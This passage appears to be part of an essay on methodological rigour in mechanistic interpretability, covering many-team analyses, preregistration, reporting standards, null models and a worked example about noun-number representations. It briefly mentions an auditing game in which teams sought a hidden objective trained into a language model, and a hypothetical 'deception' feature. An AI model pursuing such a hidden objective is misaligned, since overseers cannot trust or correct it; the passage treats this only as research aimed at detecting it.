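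A multiverse analysis can't replace having independent teams analyse the same data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* followed 73 teams and tried to catalogue every decision they made. Those decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results, and the teams' expertise and prior beliefs also explained little. A grid of 180 listed choices may therefore miss much of what makes analysts' results differ.

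Interpretability doesn't yet seem to have a study in which many teams analyse the same activations. The closest is a blind auditing game in which four teams investigated a language model trained to have a hidden objective, and three found it. The organisers could count successes because they knew the objective, but the game didn't test whether teams would agree about an objective that nobody knew in advance.

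*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an unplanned case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found each partly right and traced the conflict to differences in method.

An exercise on transitions could improve on the brain-imaging one. Organisers could give teams activations from three training runs: one whose transition is disputed, one with a transition the organisers planted, and one that changes smoothly. They could then measure how often teams miss the planted transition and how often they report a false one in the smooth run.

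### Fixing the criteria in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the measure and the criterion for success before seeing the data. It prevents a researcher from choosing the criterion to suit the result. For a transition, the plan would specify the layers, the similarity measure, the interval in which the change should occur, the maximum width that counts as abrupt, and the outcome that would refute the claim.

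One researcher described two failed predictions of this kind on an online forum in 2026. The hypothesis was that a transformer's residual stream contains a piece of information only if the model needs it to predict the next token. A model that continues a path through a maze needs its current position and the goal, but not the starting cell. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe would identify the starting cell at most 0.10 more accurately in a trained model than in an untrained one, but the difference was 0.15.

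The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow for attention copying information forward from distinctive places in the input. In the next test, on web-server logs, a probe could read the size of the first request, as predicted. But it could also read a running count of large responses, which should have been absent under the new hypothesis. The difference from an untrained model was 0.29, or 0.22 after an unplanned control for position. The dated files show which version of the hypothesis came before which result. Without them, readers might have seen only the final version and assumed that it had predicted all the results.

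McCann's preprint on rotation between seeds also set thresholds in advance. McCann wrote a description of a small bracket-reading transformer and set four criteria for it. One required a measure of the difference between the description's output probabilities and the model's to be at most 0.0001. The result was 0.000174, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold.

As McCann says, the other three criteria could hardly fail. One compared weights, which matched perfectly because the description was the trained model itself with labels added. The other two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of removing components. The planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding, and the correlation rose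 above 0.999.

The preprint calls a change to the training penalty the project's "one deviation" from its plan, but it also describes replacing the prediction method, changing how the description was built, and using a tenth of the planned samples. More importantly, McCann had not fixed the rotation hypothesis in advance. It emerged as an explanation when three of the criteria failed between seeds. That is a legitimate way to find a hypothesis, but the four thresholds give it no extra support.

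Mahale's plan was more convincing because it could fail, and one of its hypotheses did turn out to be wrong. Mahale drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, set the threshold for an unacceptable flip rate at 20%, and recorded deviations from the plan with their dates. A replication on Pythia-160M has its own published plan, but Mahale has not yet run it.

The date on a preregistered plan doesn't show whether the researcher had already looked at the data. This is a problem for studies of Pythia, because anyone can download its checkpoints. A researcher can reduce it by developing the analysis on one seed, publishing the plan, and testing it on the other nine. Preregistration also leaves the choice of pipeline untested, as *Perspectives on Machine Learning* notes, since the planned analysis is still only one of many possible analyses. Preregistration and multiverse analysis work well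 together if the researcher preregisters the full set of pipelines.

### Reporting standards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow for reporting results. For a transition, it might look like this:

- State the target, such as how a model represents plural nouns in web text, and the explanations under consideration, such as a step, a logistic curve and a straight line.
- Report how badly the best explanation fits. If even the best curve has a large error, the question of which one wins matters little.
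- Say whether the data single out one explanation. If a step and a logistic curve fit equally well, report both.
- Give the uncertainty over seeds, datasets, checkpoints and analysis choices.
- Compare the result with suitable null models.
- State whether the claim describes the activations, predicts something or concerns cause and effect.

The paper presents these commitments as literal requirements and its mathematical notation as optional. It also acknowledges that a researcher can still choose a target that favours a preferred explanation. Reporting the choice doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers notice it.

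Mechanistic Validity, a website that grades interpretability claims, uses criteria from five fields, including pharmacology and measurement theory. Its *Case Study* on SAE features rates them between "proposed" and "causally suggestive", the site's lowest tiers. The main objection is that the features may be properties of the dictionary rather than the model. The case study also describes some of the evidence as circular, because researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then cite those texts as evidence for the name. It also objects that researchers often demonstrate a feature's effect by forcing it to five or ten times its normal strength, which may push the network into states it never enters on its own.

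Mechanistic Validity asks whether another seed or method finds the same feature. It says that nobody has systematically measured the overlap between seeds across a whole dictionary, but Paulo and Belrose have, as have Gerasimov and colleagues. Their figures support the site's low rating for reliability. The site's criteria suggest three further tests for a feature that seems to appear at a certain checkpoint. For example, a "deception" feature should stay inactive on fiction and sarcasm, a separately trained probe should find a similar direction, and changing the feature within its normal range should affect deceptive answers more than other answers.

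### Objections to stricter standards

Researchers often find a phenomenon by looking at many plots without a plan, and strict rules might discourage that. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from free-form work, but they think interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its framework. This is reasonable as long as an exploratory paper presents its result as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a turn in a PCA plot can publish the plot at once and call the turn a "transition" only after new data confirm it.

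A more serious objection is the amount of compute these checks require. *The Dead Salmons* argues that most of them need no retraining. Rotating or shuffling stored activations takes little compute, and 20 null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This answers the objection for null models but not for repeated training, because nobody will train a frontier model ten times to see whether a transition recurs. Researchers can repeatedly train smaller models from the same family, or restart the large run from a checkpoint with a new data order, but neither is a full substitute. Otherwise, they can limit the claim to the one run they observed, which requires no extra compute.

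Some engineers care more about whether an explanation is useful than whether it is true. A warning signal for misbehaviour could be valuable even if it is only a by-product. *The Dead Salmons* argues that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fine-tuning runs produce a misaligned model, and a spike in some internal measure occurs in 45 of them. If the spike also occurs in 30% of the harmless runs, it will raise 285 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven will be correct. Engineers don't need to show that the spike causes anything, but they do need to measure how often it occurs in harmless runs.

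### Claims and the evidence they need

The table is a synthesis of the tests described so far, not a standard that any body has adopted.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The representation changed | A measure that ignores rotation, computed without projection on inputs that played no part in finding the change, with its uncertainty |
| The change exceeds what null models produce | The whole pipeline, including any search over layers and checkpoints, run on at least 19 suitable null models |
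| The change recurs | Results from all defensible pipelines, and from several new training runs shown separately |
| The change is abrupt | Closely spaced checkpoints, linear and logarithmic axes, and a better fit than gradual curves allow, with a range for the width |
| The change has a function | Interventions on the claimed structure, with matched controls, in the task that the claim is about |
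| The change is independently confirmed | Another team's study with its own prompts, runs and method, and criteria fixed in advance |

The first three claims build on each other, but how abruptly a change happens does not determine whether it affects the model's behaviour. Even a gradual change may be essential. Independent confirmation applies only to what the other team tested. If that team repeats the measurements but not the interventions, only the original study supports the claim that the change affects behaviour.

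### From a first plot to a permitted wording

A hypothetical team trains a small language model and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In a PCA plot of layer 12, singular and plural nouns form one cloud at step 4,000 and two clusters at step 5,000. The model also gets better at choosing between "is" and "are" around that time. The team writes in its draft abstract, "Language models undergo a sudden reorganisation that gives rise to grammatical agreement."

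The team first measures the separation on new sentences, without PCA. The distance between the two group averages, divided by the spread within the groups, rises from 0.8 to 2.4 between the two checkpoints. This supports the claim that the separation tripled in this model at this layer.

Networks with random weights score about 0.5, because plural nouns contain different tokens from singular ones. Most of the separation at step 4,000 therefore needs no learning. The team next divides the nouns into two random groups 99 times, each time searching all layers and intervals for the largest rise, as it did with the real groups. None of the 99 random divisions produces a rise as large as 1.6, so the p-value is 0.01. The team can add that the change is specific to grammatical number rather than something any division of the nouns would show.

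They then run 180 pipelines, and the separation at least doubles between steps 3,000 and 6,000 in 144 of them. All 36 exceptions use the earliest of the four layers, so the authors restrict the claim to the middle and late layers. Nine of ten new training runs show the change. This supports a true rate above 61% for this training setup, so it is fair to say that the change "usually" occurs.

To test whether the change is sudden, the team restarts training from step 3,000 and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. The rise from 10% to 90% takes between 900 and 1,600 steps, and a logistic curve fits much better than a step function. The plot had looked abrupt because the original checkpoints were so far apart, and the team has to drop the claim that the change is sudden.

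The team then removes the direction that separates the two groups. Accuracy on "is" and "are" falls from 92% to 61%, but stays at 90% when the team instead removes another direction with equal variance. Moving singular nouns to the plural average makes the model choose "are" in most cases. The trained model therefore uses this difference. To find out whether the separation also caused the improvement during training, the team would have to delay the separation, for example with a training penalty, and see whether the improvement came later too, without a general loss of ability.

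No other team has studied the effect, and all the runs used one architecture and one dataset, so a claim about "language models" is too broad. The abstract can now read: "In nine of ten new runs of one small model, singular and plural nouns separated in the middle and late layers over roughly 1,000 to 1,500 steps. In the model we tested, removing this separation impaired the choice between 'is' and 'are'."
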